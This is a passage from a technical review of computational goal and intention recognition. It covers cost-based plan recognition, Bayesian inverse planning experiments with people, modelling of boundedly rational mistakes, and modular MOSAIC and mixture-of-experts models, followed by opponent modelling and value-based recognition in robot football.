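Their argument has two steps. The first replaces c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that avoids the observations, with the cost of the cheapest plan of any kind. The two are equal unless every cheapest path to the goal passes through the observed positions. The second step splits the cost of a path through the observations into the part up to the actor's present position and the part from there to the goal. The first part is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares goals. What remains is

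score(G) = cost from present position to G − cost from start to G

and the goal with the lowest score is the most probable. At (1,1), A scores 4 − 4 = 0 and B scores 6 − 8 = −2, so B leads, as before. It would lead by the same margin if the actor had wandered about for an hour before arriving at (1,1). Only the ranking carries over, however. Put into the likelihood formula in place of Δ, these scores give B a probability of 0.64, where the full method gave 0.81.

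Masters and Sardina have airport surveillance in mind. Since the score doesn't depend on the route, security staff could work out beforehand where in the terminal a given gate is the most probable destination, and watch only those places. Masters and Sardina tested the methods on maps from the video game StarCraft and on layouts of connected rooms. In the rooms, the full method often needed more than three minutes per problem, while the simplified ones took between 3 and 7 seconds. Every method ranked the same goal first or equal first. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain* (2018), a shorter account of the same work, had already reported that the version that replaces only the second plan ran up to twelve times faster.

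The result holds under three conditions:

- The observer knows where the actor started.
- An observation reveals everything about the actor's state that affects the cost of reaching the goals.
- The actor passed through the observed positions in the order in which the observer saw them.

Movement on a map usually meets all three conditions, but other activities often don't. Masters and Sardina imagine someone who loads a gun and is later seen arriving at an airport. The candidate goals are to shoot an ambassador and to go on holiday. The arrival alone fits both, and only the earlier observation separates them. Even driving can break the second condition. If one destination is so far away that the driver must first detour for petrol, the cost of reaching the present position depends on the destination and no longer cancels.

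There is also an exception on the grid itself, after the first move right. The full method favours A with a probability of 0.64, because an actor bound for A that avoided this move would need 6 steps instead of 4. The simplified score ties A with B. It can never put A ahead, even when the actor is standing on A, because one of the shortest routes to B runs through A. Masters and Sardina derive a radius around each goal within which that goal is certain to be the most probable. The radius is 4 steps for B and zero for A.

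They doubt that the full method does better in such cases. Their example is a passenger who boards a Circle Line train at Edgware Road in London and is next seen at Great Portland Street. King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street all lie further along in the same direction. The full method ranks King's Cross first, because going the other way round would have been the longest detour for a passenger headed there. Bayes' rule supports this, since a passenger is less likely to pick the wrong direction when the mistake would add more to the journey. But the passenger has so far chosen only a direction, and watching them for longer would add nothing until the train reaches King's Cross.

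A more general weakness, which the full method shares, is that the ranking of goals is the same for someone who zigzags past six gates before arriving near a seventh as for someone who walks straight there. Most people would think the direct walk was better evidence that the person was heading for the seventh gate.

### How people judge goals in mazes

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgments follow this kind of calculation. They showed participants animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares and told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. The maze had three marked goals and a wall rising from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

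Participants' ratings depended on what the alien could have done instead. When the wall had a gap and the alien went round the wall, they thought it less likely to be heading for the corner just behind the wall, since an alien going there would have used the gap. When the wall was solid, the same movement did not make that corner seem less likely. Inverse planning predicts this pattern because the probability of a move depends on the alternatives.

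The researchers compared four models. All of them use the softmax rule, but they differ in what they allow a goal to be:

- In the fixed-goal model, the alien has one destination throughout.
- In the changing-goal model, it may switch to another destination after any move, with a probability that the researchers fit to the data.
- In the subgoal model, it may visit some other place on the way to its final destination.
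- The latest-move rule looks only at the most recent move. It is the extreme case of the changing-goal model, in which the past says nothing about the present goal.

On the grid, if the actor's goal is fixed, B has a probability of 0.74 after the move up. If the actor has a 25% chance of choosing its goal again between the two moves, the first move counts for less and B's probability is 0.76. If only the latest move counts, it is 0.82.

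In the first of three experiments, 16 participants judged the goal as the path unfolded. In the second, another 16 saw the path up to a late point and then judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 participants watched up to four complete paths by the same alien and predicted which way it would go from a new starting point. Some of these aliens always passed through the same spot, even when it was out of their way. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average judgments.

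| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model fails in the second experiment because it has to give the same answer for every moment of a path, while people's answers vary. In the third, it always predicts the direct route. The changing-goal model can explain a detour as a change of goal, but it gives no basis for predicting the same detour next time.

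An observer who allows for subgoals can explain too much, because any wobble in a path could mean that the actor wanted to visit that exact spot. Bayes' rule limits this if complicated goals have a lower prior. A small deviation is then more likely to be an accident. A large one, or one that recurs from different starting points, is so unlikely to be an accident that a subgoal becomes the more probable explanation despite its low prior. Participants' predictions followed the same pattern. Longer detours and more repetitions made them more confident that the alien would go through the spot again.

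The evidence that people take the whole path into account is weaker than the high correlations suggest. In the first experiment, the latest-move rule did almost as well as the best model, because on most paths the current heading is enough to judge the goal. The gap came from a small group of animations in which the last moves were ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. In these, participants thought the upper corner nearly twice as likely as the lower one because the alien had gone round the wall, while under the latest-move rule the two were about equally likely.

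No single model matched the participants best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose whichever kind of goal best explains everything they have seen in a given setting. They calculated how probable the movements shown in each experiment were under each model, and the model that gave the highest probability always matched the participants best. Their explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results and did not test it in a new experiment.

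The setting also made the task easy. The researchers told participants that the dot was an agent and, in the first two experiments, marked its possible goals. Finding the shortest way through a small maze takes little effort. Baker and colleagues add that their results cannot show whether people apply a theory of rational action or run their own planning in reverse, since the same equations describe both.

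### Actors who make mistakes

The softmax model assumes that an actor knows the exact value of every move but sometimes picks a bad one at random. People more often go wrong because they didn't think far enough ahead, as when they shut the front door and realise that the keys are inside. An observer using the softmax model will look for a goal that makes such a mistake sensible, and so infer the wrong goal.

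Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, model an actor that plans as it goes:

1. If the actor already has a plan for the present situation, it follows that plan.
2. If not, it draws a random budget for thinking and searches for a way to the goal until it finds one or the budget runs out. A rough estimate of the remaining distance guides the search. The actor then adopts the plan it has reached, even if that plan stops short of the goal.
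3. It carries out the next action, with a small chance of doing something else by accident.

In tasks where the goal is complicated, the actor may also confuse it with a similar one for a while.

The first experiment used a maze in which coloured gems lie behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The researchers designed 16 paths, most of them with mistakes, and asked participants at several points which gem the actor wanted. In one path, the actor uses a key on the first door towards the red gem without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the next door. Participants recognised that the actor wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though it could no longer reach it. The softmax model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still in reach, because the model assumes that an actor that wanted the red gem would not have wasted the key.

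In the second experiment, an actor stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words that the participants knew beforehand. When the actor built "paer", participants guessed that the intended word was "pear". The softmax model assigned a higher probability to "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across all 16 paths, the new model's correlation with participants' judgments was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, and it was the best model tested in both. But models with only random errors did slightly better when the actor in the maze merely took a few false steps. With the blocks, the softmax model also handled poor planning well, probably because the actor corrected its mistakes within one or two moves, which made them hard to tell from accidents. Limited planning therefore seems to matter most for mistakes that last or that the actor cannot undo. The researchers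 wrote the mistakes themselves to match the categories in their model, so the results don't show whether, or how often, real actors make such mistakes. Mistaken beliefs, such as thinking that a door is unlocked, need a different model that infers beliefs and goals together.

Participants could infer an agent's goal without understanding its mistakes. When asked afterwards, 81% had noticed that something went wrong in the maze and 70% with the blocks. But with the blocks, they correctly identified accidental actions only a fifth of the time.

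Exact calculation with this model is infeasible because the observer would have to consider every budget and every partial plan. Alanqary and colleagues use an approximation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published in 2020. The observer simulates about a hundred actors for each candidate goal, each with its own partial plan. After every observed step, simulated actors that behaved like the real one gain weight and the others lose it. A goal's probability is the share of the total weight held by actors with that goal. A simulated actor has to plan only when its current plan runs out or no longer fits, and then only a little way ahead. Assuming a short-sighted actor therefore reduces the observer's computation as well as making the model more realistic.

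### Too many goals to list

Every method so far does some computation for each candidate goal. Ramírez and Geffner's method runs the planner twice per goal. The table gives average times from their 2010 results when the observer had seen half of the actor's actions. The percentages show how often the true goal ranked first or tied for first.

| Problem | Candidate goals | Planner that finds the cheapest plan | Planner that stops at its first plan |
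|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling words with blocks | 20 | 1,423 seconds, 100% | 53 seconds, 54% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 15 | 104 seconds, 100% | 4.4 seconds, 100% |
| Preparing meals | 3 | 219 seconds, 100% | 0.7 seconds, 100% |
| Student activities on a campus | 2 | 1.1 seconds, 100% | 0.8 seconds, 80% |

The difficulty of each planning problem matters as much as the number of goals, since considering three possible meals took longer than considering fifteen possible attacks. But the number of possible goals grows quickly when each goal combines several parts. Six different letter blocks can form 720 towers. If the observer had to consider all of them instead of 20 words, the slower planner would need about 14 hours at the same speed. Faster computers help, but adding a seventh block multiplies the number of towers by seven.

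A short list, on the other hand, may leave out the true goal. Amado and colleagues note that most methods assume the true goal is listed, and the probabilities add up to 1 whether it is or not. Suppose the actor on the grid wants a third goal, C, at (1,4). Moving right and then up is an efficient start towards C. Under the softmax model, an actor heading for C makes these two moves 31% of the time, compared with 19% for B and 7% for A. With C on the list, its probability is 0.54 and B's is 0.34. Without C, the observer gives B a probability of 0.74 and has no sign that a goal is missing. A partial remedy is to add a randomly moving actor as another candidate. Its probability rises if the behaviour fits none of the listed goals, but here the behaviour fits B too well for this to help.

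People seem to avoid both problems by thinking of possible goals as they watch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled this in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), again using lettered blocks but with hundreds of possible words. In the model, what the actor has already built suggests candidates, so a stack reading "ea" suggests words that contain those letters. Inverse planning then discards the words that would make the actor's moves irrational. The model was about as accurate as an exact calculation over all the words, with far less computation. It also matched people's guesses better than the exact calculation did, including their errors when the first few letters were misleading.

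Letters suit this approach because part of a word is a good clue to the whole. For everyday behaviour, researchers use large language models, which can suggest why someone might be carrying a ladder across a street. In *AutoToM* (2025), Zhang and colleagues use a language model to propose possible goals and beliefs for a person in a story or a described scene, and to estimate how probable the person's actions would be under each proposal. Bayes' rule then combines the estimates. If the result is too uncertain, the program adds more mental states or earlier events to the calculation. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues keep a set of hypotheses in ordinary language and reweight them after each new action, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do with their simulated actors.

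These programs no longer need anyone to write down the goals, because a language model proposes them. The language model also estimates how probable each action is given a goal. A poor proposal does little harm because the observed actions will soon make it improbable, but a poor likelihood estimate directly distorts the answer, and Bayes' rule can't correct it. Where a model of the environment exists, an observer can take the proposals from the language model and compute the likelihoods with a planner, whose cost differences anyone can check. In a kitchen or on a street, such a model is usually missing, so the likelihoods have to come from the language model too.

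## Competing modules: MOSAIC and mixture-of-experts models

Inverse planning needs a model of what actions do, and nobody has written one for an ordinary kitchen. But a person who can pour tea has already learned a model for that task. Wolpert, Doya and Kawato (2003), in *A unifying computational framework for motor control and social interaction*, propose that people use this knowledge to understand each other. An observer with many controllers for its own movements can work out what an actor is doing by finding which controller would have produced the movement it sees.

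Their argument starts from how hard it would be to learn about another person from scratch. Someone learning to use their own arm can try any command and sense the result within a fraction of a second. Another person has far more hidden variables, may take days to respond, and can walk away after a bad experience. Wolpert and colleagues think the usual methods of motor learning would fail at this task, and that people manage it because their brains are alike, which makes one's own controllers a good first guess at anyone else's. They also point to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another animal act. These cells suggest that the motor system takes part in observation, but not that it makes the comparisons described below.

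### Dividing a task among experts

The modular idea goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991). A mixture of experts consists of several small networks, the experts, and a gating network that sets how much weight each expert gets for each input. All the networks train together, so each expert comes to specialise in some of the cases without anyone labelling them beforehand. In a test on telling vowels apart, the procedure split the task into parts that very simple networks could handle.

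Hiroaki Gomi and Mitsuo Kawato applied the mixture-of-experts idea in 1993 to an arm that handles different objects, with limited success. Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato explain in *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control* (2001) that a single gating network had to use a single error signal to learn to distinguish all the situations. Their model, MOSAIC (modular selection and identification for control), gives every module a predictor. The module that predicts best gets the most weight, so the division of labour no longer depends on one central network.

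### From prediction errors to responsibilities

Each MOSAIC module pairs a controller with a predictor. The controller, or inverse model, computes a motor command from the current state and a desired state. The predictor, or forward model, predicts the next state from the current state and a motor command.

Wolpert and colleagues illustrate this with the example of someone lifting a teapot that may be full or empty. The brain sends a command to the arm and a copy to two predictors. The one for an empty pot predicts that it will leave the table early and rise high, while the one for a full pot predicts a later and lower lift. If the pot rises early, the "empty" predictor has the smaller error, and its controller takes over the rest of the movement.

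To turn errors into weights, Haruno and colleagues assume that a module's predictions are correct apart from Gaussian noise. The likelihood of module i is then

lᵢ = exp(−|x − x̂ᵢ|² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

where x is the state that actually followed, x̂ᵢ is the state that the module predicted, and σ is the typical size of the noise. The responsibility signal is

λᵢ = πᵢ lᵢ / Σ πⱼ lⱼ

where the sum runs over all modules. This is Bayes' rule again, with modules in place of candidate goals. The prior πᵢ comes from a further network that looks at cues available before the movement, such as the size of the pot. The final command is the average of all the controllers' commands, weighted by responsibility. The same weights determine how much each module learns from its error, so modules improve mainly at what they already do best.

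Haruno and colleagues tested the model on a simulated arm that followed a set path while holding one of three objects, with a switch to a different object every five seconds. After 200 runs, each module had specialised in one object, and the masses implied by their predictors were within 0.01 kg of the true ones. In another test, each object had its own visual shape until the researchers gave a heavy object the shape of a light one. The model selected the module for the light object before the movement began, then switched to the correct module soon after the arm started to move.

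In its basic form, the likelihood depends only on the latest observation, so brief noise can cause a switch to the wrong module. Haruno and colleagues reduce unnecessary switching with a hidden Markov model, which adds a table of the probabilities that one module will follow another. If changes are rare, a module that has just been right starts with a high prior. This version made less than half the error of the original when the object changed every 200 steps, but did slightly worse when it changed every 50. Part of the improvement may have come from σ, which only the new version adjusted automatically.

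An observer can likewise judge other people's intentions from their latest move alone or also consider their earlier moves, as in Baker and colleagues' maze models.

### Using the modules to watch someone else

Wolpert and colleagues describe imitation in three stages:

1. The observer converts what it sees into the kind of information its motor system uses, such as joint angles.
2. Each controller works out the command it would give in the actor's situation. The command goes to the module's own predictor instead of to the muscles, and the observer compares the predicted state with what the actor does next. The errors give a responsibility for each module.
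3. The observer activates the winning modules in the same order to reproduce the movement.

In ordinary control, such as when a person lifts a teapot, all the predictors receive a copy of the same command. In the second stage, the observer cannot see the actor's commands, so each controller has to generate its own. A module therefore wins only if its controller would have produced the movement and its predictor correctly forecasts the result.

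Suppose an observer on the grid has one module for reaching A, which moves right along the row, and one for reaching B, which stays close to the diagonal and starts by moving right. The priors are equal and σ is 1. Both modules predict the actor's move right, so their responsibilities stay at 0.5. From (1,0), module A predicts (2,0) and module B predicts (1,1). The actor moves to (1,1), which is a squared distance of 2 from module A's prediction. Module A's likelihood is therefore e⁻¹, or 0.37, times module B's, and

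λ(B) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73

With σ = 0.5, the same error has a larger effect, and module B's responsibility is 0.98. The choice of σ matters in much the same way as the choice of β in inverse planning.

The answer also depends on the observer's own habits. If its B module goes up the left side first and then across, module B mispredicts the first move and module A mispredicts the second, so the modules tie. Inverse planning with the softmax rule avoids this because it gives equally efficient moves the same probability.

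Over a longer movement, the winning modules form a sequence, such as 2, 4, 1, which is much shorter than a description of every joint's full path. In preliminary simulations, a program used such sequences to learn by observation how to swing a jointed stick upright. Wolpert and colleagues assume that the observer already has the joint angles, but obtaining them is a large part of the problem for an observer with only eyes or a camera.

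An observer could also recognise movements without using controllers, by learning what each movement looks like. Wolpert and colleagues give two reasons for preferring controllers. First, controllers produce speech and gestures, so a model that includes controllers is closer to how people actually produce them. Second, one person's controllers should resemble another's more closely than an arbitrary network would. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't compare the two approaches on data.

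### Higher levels for sequences and goals

The teapot modules represent conditions rather than purposes. An observer may learn from a slow, heavy lift that the pot is full, but not whether the person wants to pour tea or clear the table. The controllers in Haruno and colleagues' simulations also need the actor's desired next state as an input, which an observer doesn't know.

Wolpert and colleagues therefore propose a hierarchical version, HMOSAIC. The lowest modules control elements of movement, the middle ones control sequences of these elements, and the top ones represent goals, such as getting a drink of water. Higher modules send down prior probabilities that favour the lower modules they need, and lower modules send up their responsibilities, which show what is happening. Each higher module predicts the next responsibilities on the level below, just as the lowest modules predict the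 next state of the arm.

When the observer watches someone else, the responsibilities would pass upwards through the same levels. A reach, a grasp and a lift might together fit a sequence for picking up a glass, and that sequence might fit the goal of drinking. An observer with this goal in its own hierarchy could then achieve it differently, for example with the other hand. If the movement is meaningless or the goal unfamiliar, the explanation would stop at a lower level, and the observer could only copy the movement itself.

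None of this had been tested as a method of understanding others. Simulations had shown that the hierarchy could control several objects and learn the order in which they tended to appear, but Wolpert and colleagues say they had not yet simulated hierarchical action understanding.

Even a working hierarchy would not settle every question about intention. Demiris (2007), in *Prediction of intent in robotics and multi-agent systems*, gives the example of someone who pushes you, either in anger or to get you out of danger. The observer has to look at the surroundings to tell which. Demiris concludes that more theoretical work is needed to link the motor intentions these models predict to wider reasoning about minds.

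### Separate modules for rewards: MOSAIC-MR

Sugimoto, Haruno and colleagues (2012), in *MOSAIC for Multiple-Reward Environments*, represent goals more directly. Their system, MOSAIC-MR, has three sets of modules:

- Reward modules predict the immediate reward.
- Forward modules predict how the environment will change.
- Control modules estimate the value of each state and choose actions.

The sets are separate because goals and physical conditions can change independently. Sugimoto and colleagues ask whether a robot that can play tennis and squash should have to learn from scratch to play tennis with a squash racket.

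Each set has its own responsibility signal, calculated with the same Gaussian formula. For a reward module, the error is the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted. For a control module, it is the temporal-difference error, which measures whether the module's values are consistent with what happens next:

δ = r − V/τ + dV/dt

Here r is the reward, V is the value of the current state, dV/dt is its rate of change, and τ is how far ahead the agent looks. On the grid, without discounting, every step gives a reward of −1. A step towards the goal raises the value by 1, so the error is zero. A step away from the goal lowers the value by 1, so the error is −2.

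In one of their experiments, two agents, a learner and its partner, push the same pendulum. The partner wants it to lean either left or right but is too weak to lift it alone, so the learner has to help. The partner switches its goal whenever its accumulated effort reaches a limit, and a downward wind starts or stops every 100 trials. The learner can't observe the partner's goal or force. It estimates the force by using its forward modules to work out what total force would explain the pendulum's movement, then subtracting its own.

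Sugimoto and colleagues compared MOSAIC-MR with an older modular method, MMRL, which selects modules only by how well they predict movement. The table shows the highest cumulative reward reached in each condition, averaged over ten runs.

| Condition | MOSAIC-MR | MMRL |
|---|---|---|
| No wind, partner wants left | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| No wind, partner wants right | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| Wind, partner wants left | 4.7 | 2.3 |
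| Wind, partner wants right | 5.0 | 1.1 |

MMRL cannot separate two goals when the wind is the same, and its results varied widely between runs. MOSAIC-MR did almost as well without wind as it had in an earlier task where it swung up the pendulum alone.

Sugimoto and colleagues say that the learner selects its policy using the partner's estimated intention, but the learner's own reward changes with the partner's goal. When the partner switches from right to left, the learner starts receiving more reward for a pendulum that leans left, and its reward modules detect the switch from that change. The experiment therefore does not show that an agent can infer a goal from movement alone. Someone watching a stranger walk right and then up receives no reward that depends on where the stranger wants to go. The experiment is better evidence for the design, since an agent whose reward changes without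 warning does better if it tracks rewards and physical conditions separately.

### HAMMER: recognition from a robot's camera

Demiris and Khadhouri (2006), in *Hierarchical attentive multiple models for execution and recognition of actions*, tested a similar idea on a robot whose only input was camera images. Their system, HAMMER, also pairs controllers with predictors and runs the pairs in parallel. A person in front of the robot moved a hand towards an object, picked it up, dropped it or moved the hand away from it. The object was either an orange or a soda can, so the robot had eight modules, one for each combination of action and object.

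The researchers wrote the predictors by hand. They make rough predictions, such as that the hand will get closer to the orange, which are either right or wrong. After each prediction, the module's confidence C changes as follows:

C increases by 1 + N if the prediction is right, and decreases by 1 + N if it is wrong

where N is the number of times the module has been right before. Five correct predictions in a row raise the confidence by 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and a mistake after that lowers it by 6. Demiris and Khadhouri chose this rule because it worked well and because it penalises a module heavily if it has had a long run of success and then starts to fail. Unlike a responsibility, the result is not a probability. It ranks the modules but doesn't tell the robot how likely it is that the leading one is correct.

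The robot identified the action correctly in all eight recorded demonstrations, each lasting about two seconds. When the person picked up the orange, the module for picking up the can came second because the two movements begin alike. The task was easy, though, because the robot had the colours of the hand and both objects in memory. The paper reports no test with an action outside the robot's repertoire.

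HAMMER also reduces the computation needed to consider many candidates. Each module requests only the information it would need to perform the action itself, such as the position of the hand, and the robot can process one module per image instead of all eight, which cuts computation by 87.5%. The robot still recognised every action under each of the four schemes the researchers tried for allocating its attention. Giving every module a turn made the leading candidates harder to separate, and always attending to the leader made the early estimates noisy. Giving the modules turns until one had a clear lead, then concentrating on that one, worked better.

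Demiris compares HAMMER to tutoring programs developed by the psychologist John Anderson. These run a model of the student's skills and insert faulty rules to see which reproduce the student's mistakes. An observer could likewise keep modules for common errors, to recognise what a person is trying to do even when they do it badly.

### Experts for different opponents

In a competitive game, an agent mainly needs to know how to respond to its opponent. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a mixture of experts for this purpose, called DRON. Each expert estimates how valuable the agent's own actions are against one type of opponent, and the agent combines the estimates:

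Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

A gating network computes the weights wᵢ from features of the opponent's past behaviour. No expert has to predict the opponent's movements. In the basic version, the experts and the gating network learn only from the agent's rewards, so nobody has to specify the types of opponent.

In a simple football game on a grid, the opponent chose at random whether to attack or defend in each game. The mixture-of-experts model earned an average reward of 0.675, against 0.616 for an ordinary network that treated the opponent as part of the environment. He and colleagues also trained ordinary networks that each faced only one type of opponent, to find out how well an agent could do in that case.

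| Agent | Against attackers | Against defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only against attackers | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Trained only against defenders | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Trained against both, no opponent model | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

The mixture comes close to the best result against both types, as He and colleagues emphasise, but so does the agent trained only against attackers. Over an equal number of games against each type, that agent would average about 0.69 and the mixture 0.68. This game therefore gives little evidence about the value of recognising the opponent, because an agent can do just as well without doing so.

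Their second test is more convincing. In quiz bowl, players hear a question gradually and can interrupt to answer. Waiting makes a correct answer more likely but gives the opponent time to answer first. The researchers used records of 3,610 people who had played online. With three experts, the mixture averaged 1.29 points per question, against 0.95 for the network without an opponent model. It gained most against players who waited for at least three quarters of the question, earning 0.56 points while the other network lost 1.01. Against these players, it had time to wait for more clues.

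The opponents all had the same goal, to score points, so the mixture distinguished them by how cautiously they played. The researchers also gave it each player's average answering time and error rate, which made this fairly easy. *Double Deep Q-Learning in Opponent Modeling* (2022) keeps the same structure but uses a different learning algorithm. As in DRON, the weights depend only on features of the opponent, not on the state of the game. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contrasts DRON with self-other modelling, which uses the agent's own policy to estimate the opponent's goal.

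MIX, a more recent system, doesn't need hand-made features. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) argue that the most useful information about an opponent depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is the opponent's next action, while in chess it also helps to anticipate later positions. MIX has four experts, which learn to predict the opponent's next action, what the opponent can currently see, the future state of the game, and the agent's own future rewards. A gating network learns how to combine them. Training uses information about the opponents that the agent won't have during play, when MIX needs only the agent's own observations and actions.

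Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested MIX on a small version of poker, a chase, a food-gathering game and a football game with six opponents. It matched or beat three existing methods in almost every setting. In a food-gathering test, blending the experts worked better than picking one at each moment. The expert that predicted the agent's own rewards mattered most in two of the four games. In poker, where the opponent holds a hidden card, the expert that predicted what the opponent could see mattered more.

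A simple classifier could identify MIX's opponent from MIX's internal signals far more often than by chance. The signals therefore contain information about the opponent's strategy, but they don't identify its goal. That is partly deliberate, because Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues object to methods that require a fixed list of goals. An agent built only to win may not need to know the opponent's goal, but one built to help would have to extract it from the signals. All the methods performed worse against opponents they had not faced in training.

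### How many modules, and what if none fits?

DRON was not very sensitive to the number of experts. Two, three or four did about equally well in football, and three did best in quiz bowl. The number of modules mattered more in the pendulum task. Sugimoto and colleagues also tested CD-RL, in which every module contains one reward predictor, one forward predictor and one controller. Covering every combination of four reward predictors and four forward predictors takes 16 modules. That version learned slowly and sometimes switched controllers unnecessarily in the middle of a swing, because the pendulum moves differently when it hangs down than when it stands upright. A version with only four modules learned faster but did much worse for one of the partner's goals than for the other. MOSAIC-MR avoided both problems by freely combining four modules of each kind.

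An observer who wants to recognise every way of reaching a goal could need far more modules. Even in the small grid world, a separate module for each of the 70 shortest routes to B would be wasteful. The hierarchy that Wolpert and colleagues propose would reduce the number of modules, since a few elements of movement can form many sequences.

Blending can also let a small set of modules handle new objects. Haruno and colleagues trained MOSAIC on four objects and then gave it a fifth, whose mass, damping and stiffness lay between those of the others. The ideal mixture of the four modules was 15%, 20%, 35% and 30%. The average responsibilities were 14%, 25%, 33% and 28%, and the arm moved about as accurately as with familiar objects. Haruno and colleagues expect worse results for objects outside the range of the original four and leave open how the modules should adapt to them. Goals are often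 harder to blend than weights. A mixture of the controllers for A and B might suit a goal halfway between them, but some pairs of goals, such as getting a drink and opening a present, have no halfway point.

If no module covers the actor's goal, responsibilities can mislead the observer in the same way as probabilities over an incomplete list of goals. Suppose again that the actor wants C, at (1,4), and the observer has only the original modules for A and B. The first two moves fit module B perfectly. The actor then keeps going up, while both modules predict a move right. Both are wrong by the same amount at every step, so module B keeps whatever lead it had.

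An observer that monitors the size of the errors, as well as comparing them, could notice that none of its modules fits and start to learn a new one. But an actor heading for B might also go up to the top row before turning right, which would cause exactly the same errors as far as (1,4). Until then, the observer can't tell whether the actor has an unfamiliar goal or is taking an unfamiliar route to a familiar one.

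## Using one's own values and policy to read another agent

An observer that predicts every movement will be wrong whenever the actor takes a different route to the same goal. To try to avoid this problem, Yasutake Takahashi, Minoru Asada and their colleagues at Osaka University developed a method for football-playing robots, from 2006 onwards, that ignores the route. The observer checks only whether the actor's situation is improving with respect to some goal, using the values it learned while practising the same behaviour itself.

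### Goals whose value keeps rising

*Behavior Acquisition in RoboCup Middle Size League Domain* (Takahashi and Asada, 2007) describes a robot that gets a reward only at its goal. If its policy is good, it moves through states of rising value.

Takahashi, Kawamata and colleagues (2007), in *Emulation and behavior understanding through shared values*, use this fact to interpret someone else's behaviour:

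1. The observer first learns a separate value function for each behaviour, such as passing or shooting.
2. While watching, it estimates the actor's situation and looks up the value of that situation under each function.
3. It infers that the actor is pursuing the behaviour whose value keeps rising.

The observer only has to know, from its own practice, how good each situation is for achieving these things, even if it doesn't want any of them at the time.

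Suppose reaching a goal on the grid gives a reward of 1, steps carry no penalty, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of a position is then 0.9 raised to the number of steps left.

| Actor's position | Value for A | Value for B |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), at the start | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| (1,0), after moving right | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| (1,1), after moving up | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Only B's value rises throughout, so the observer infers that B is the goal. A's value is higher at every point because A is closer, so the method uses changes in value rather than the level.

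If the actor had gone up first and then right, the values for B would have been the same. Takahashi and colleagues say that their method needs neither a precise model of the world nor a way to convert coordinates between viewpoints. The observer doesn't have to reconstruct the ball's exact path, as long as it can tell whether the actor's chances are improving.

The rule cannot identify a single goal when several values rise together. If C, at (1,4), is also a candidate, its value rises from 0.59 to 0.66 to 0.73, so both B and C remain possible. Choosing the goal with the largest rise would favour nearby goals, because each step towards a goal multiplies its value by about 1.11, which adds more to a value that is already high.

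If applied strictly, the rule also rejects the true goal after a single careless step. Ramírez and Geffner found the same fault in their early rule about optimal plans. An observer could compare the number of rises with the number of falls, but it would have to decide how many falls to tolerate.

Values can also rise without the actor doing anything, which is a harder problem. A striker's chance of scoring improves when a defender slips, and under the rule this would count as evidence that the striker was trying to shoot. To separate effort from luck, the observer has to estimate what would have happened if the actor had done something else. That requires a model of how the environment behaves, which the method was partly designed to avoid.

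### Learning by watching in robot football

The Osaka group worked on RoboCup, an international robot football competition. Robots in its middle size league rely on their own cameras because the rules forbid cameras above the field, so two robots see the same ball from different angles. The group tested the method by having one robot watch another demonstrate behaviours, and reported that the observer could recognise the behaviours from changes in estimated value.

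The observer must already have learned values for everything the actor might do, and this takes practice. *Mutual Development of Behavior Acquisition and Recognition Based on Value System* (Takahashi, Tamura and Asada, 2008) proposes that learning and recognition should support each other. Watching lets a robot update its values without trying everything itself, and better values help it recognise what it sees.

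For example, suppose the observer has never visited the top row of the grid and sees an actor walk from (2,4) to (3,4) and on to B. If the observer recognises B as the goal, it can assign a value of 0.9 to (3,4) and 0.81 to (2,4) without going there. The next time an actor enters the top row, the observer will know that the move is progress towards B.

*Emulation and behavior understanding through shared values* (2010), an article with the same title as the 2007 paper, reports that this loop sped up learning and improved recognition when two robots played football. The loop could also reinforce errors. If an observer mistakes a trip to C for a trip to B, it can distort its values for B, which makes it more likely to misread the next trip. The main safeguard is the observer's own practice, because trying to reach B will show which values are wrong.

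### Judging teammates' chances

Noma, Takahashi and Asada (2008), in *Cooperative/Competitive Behavior Acquisition Based on State Value Estimation of Others*, applied the same idea to a simulated game with five attackers and four defenders. The attacker with the ball chose between dribbling towards the goal to shoot and passing to a teammate. Only this player learned, while the others followed fixed rules.

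The passer bases its choice on nine values. Five describe its own options, which are four possible passes and a shot. The other four estimate how well placed each teammate is to score. To make each estimate, the passer works out what that teammate's camera would show, in particular how close the nearest defender is and how wide the goal appears. It then looks up how valuable that situation would be if the passer itself were about to shoot.

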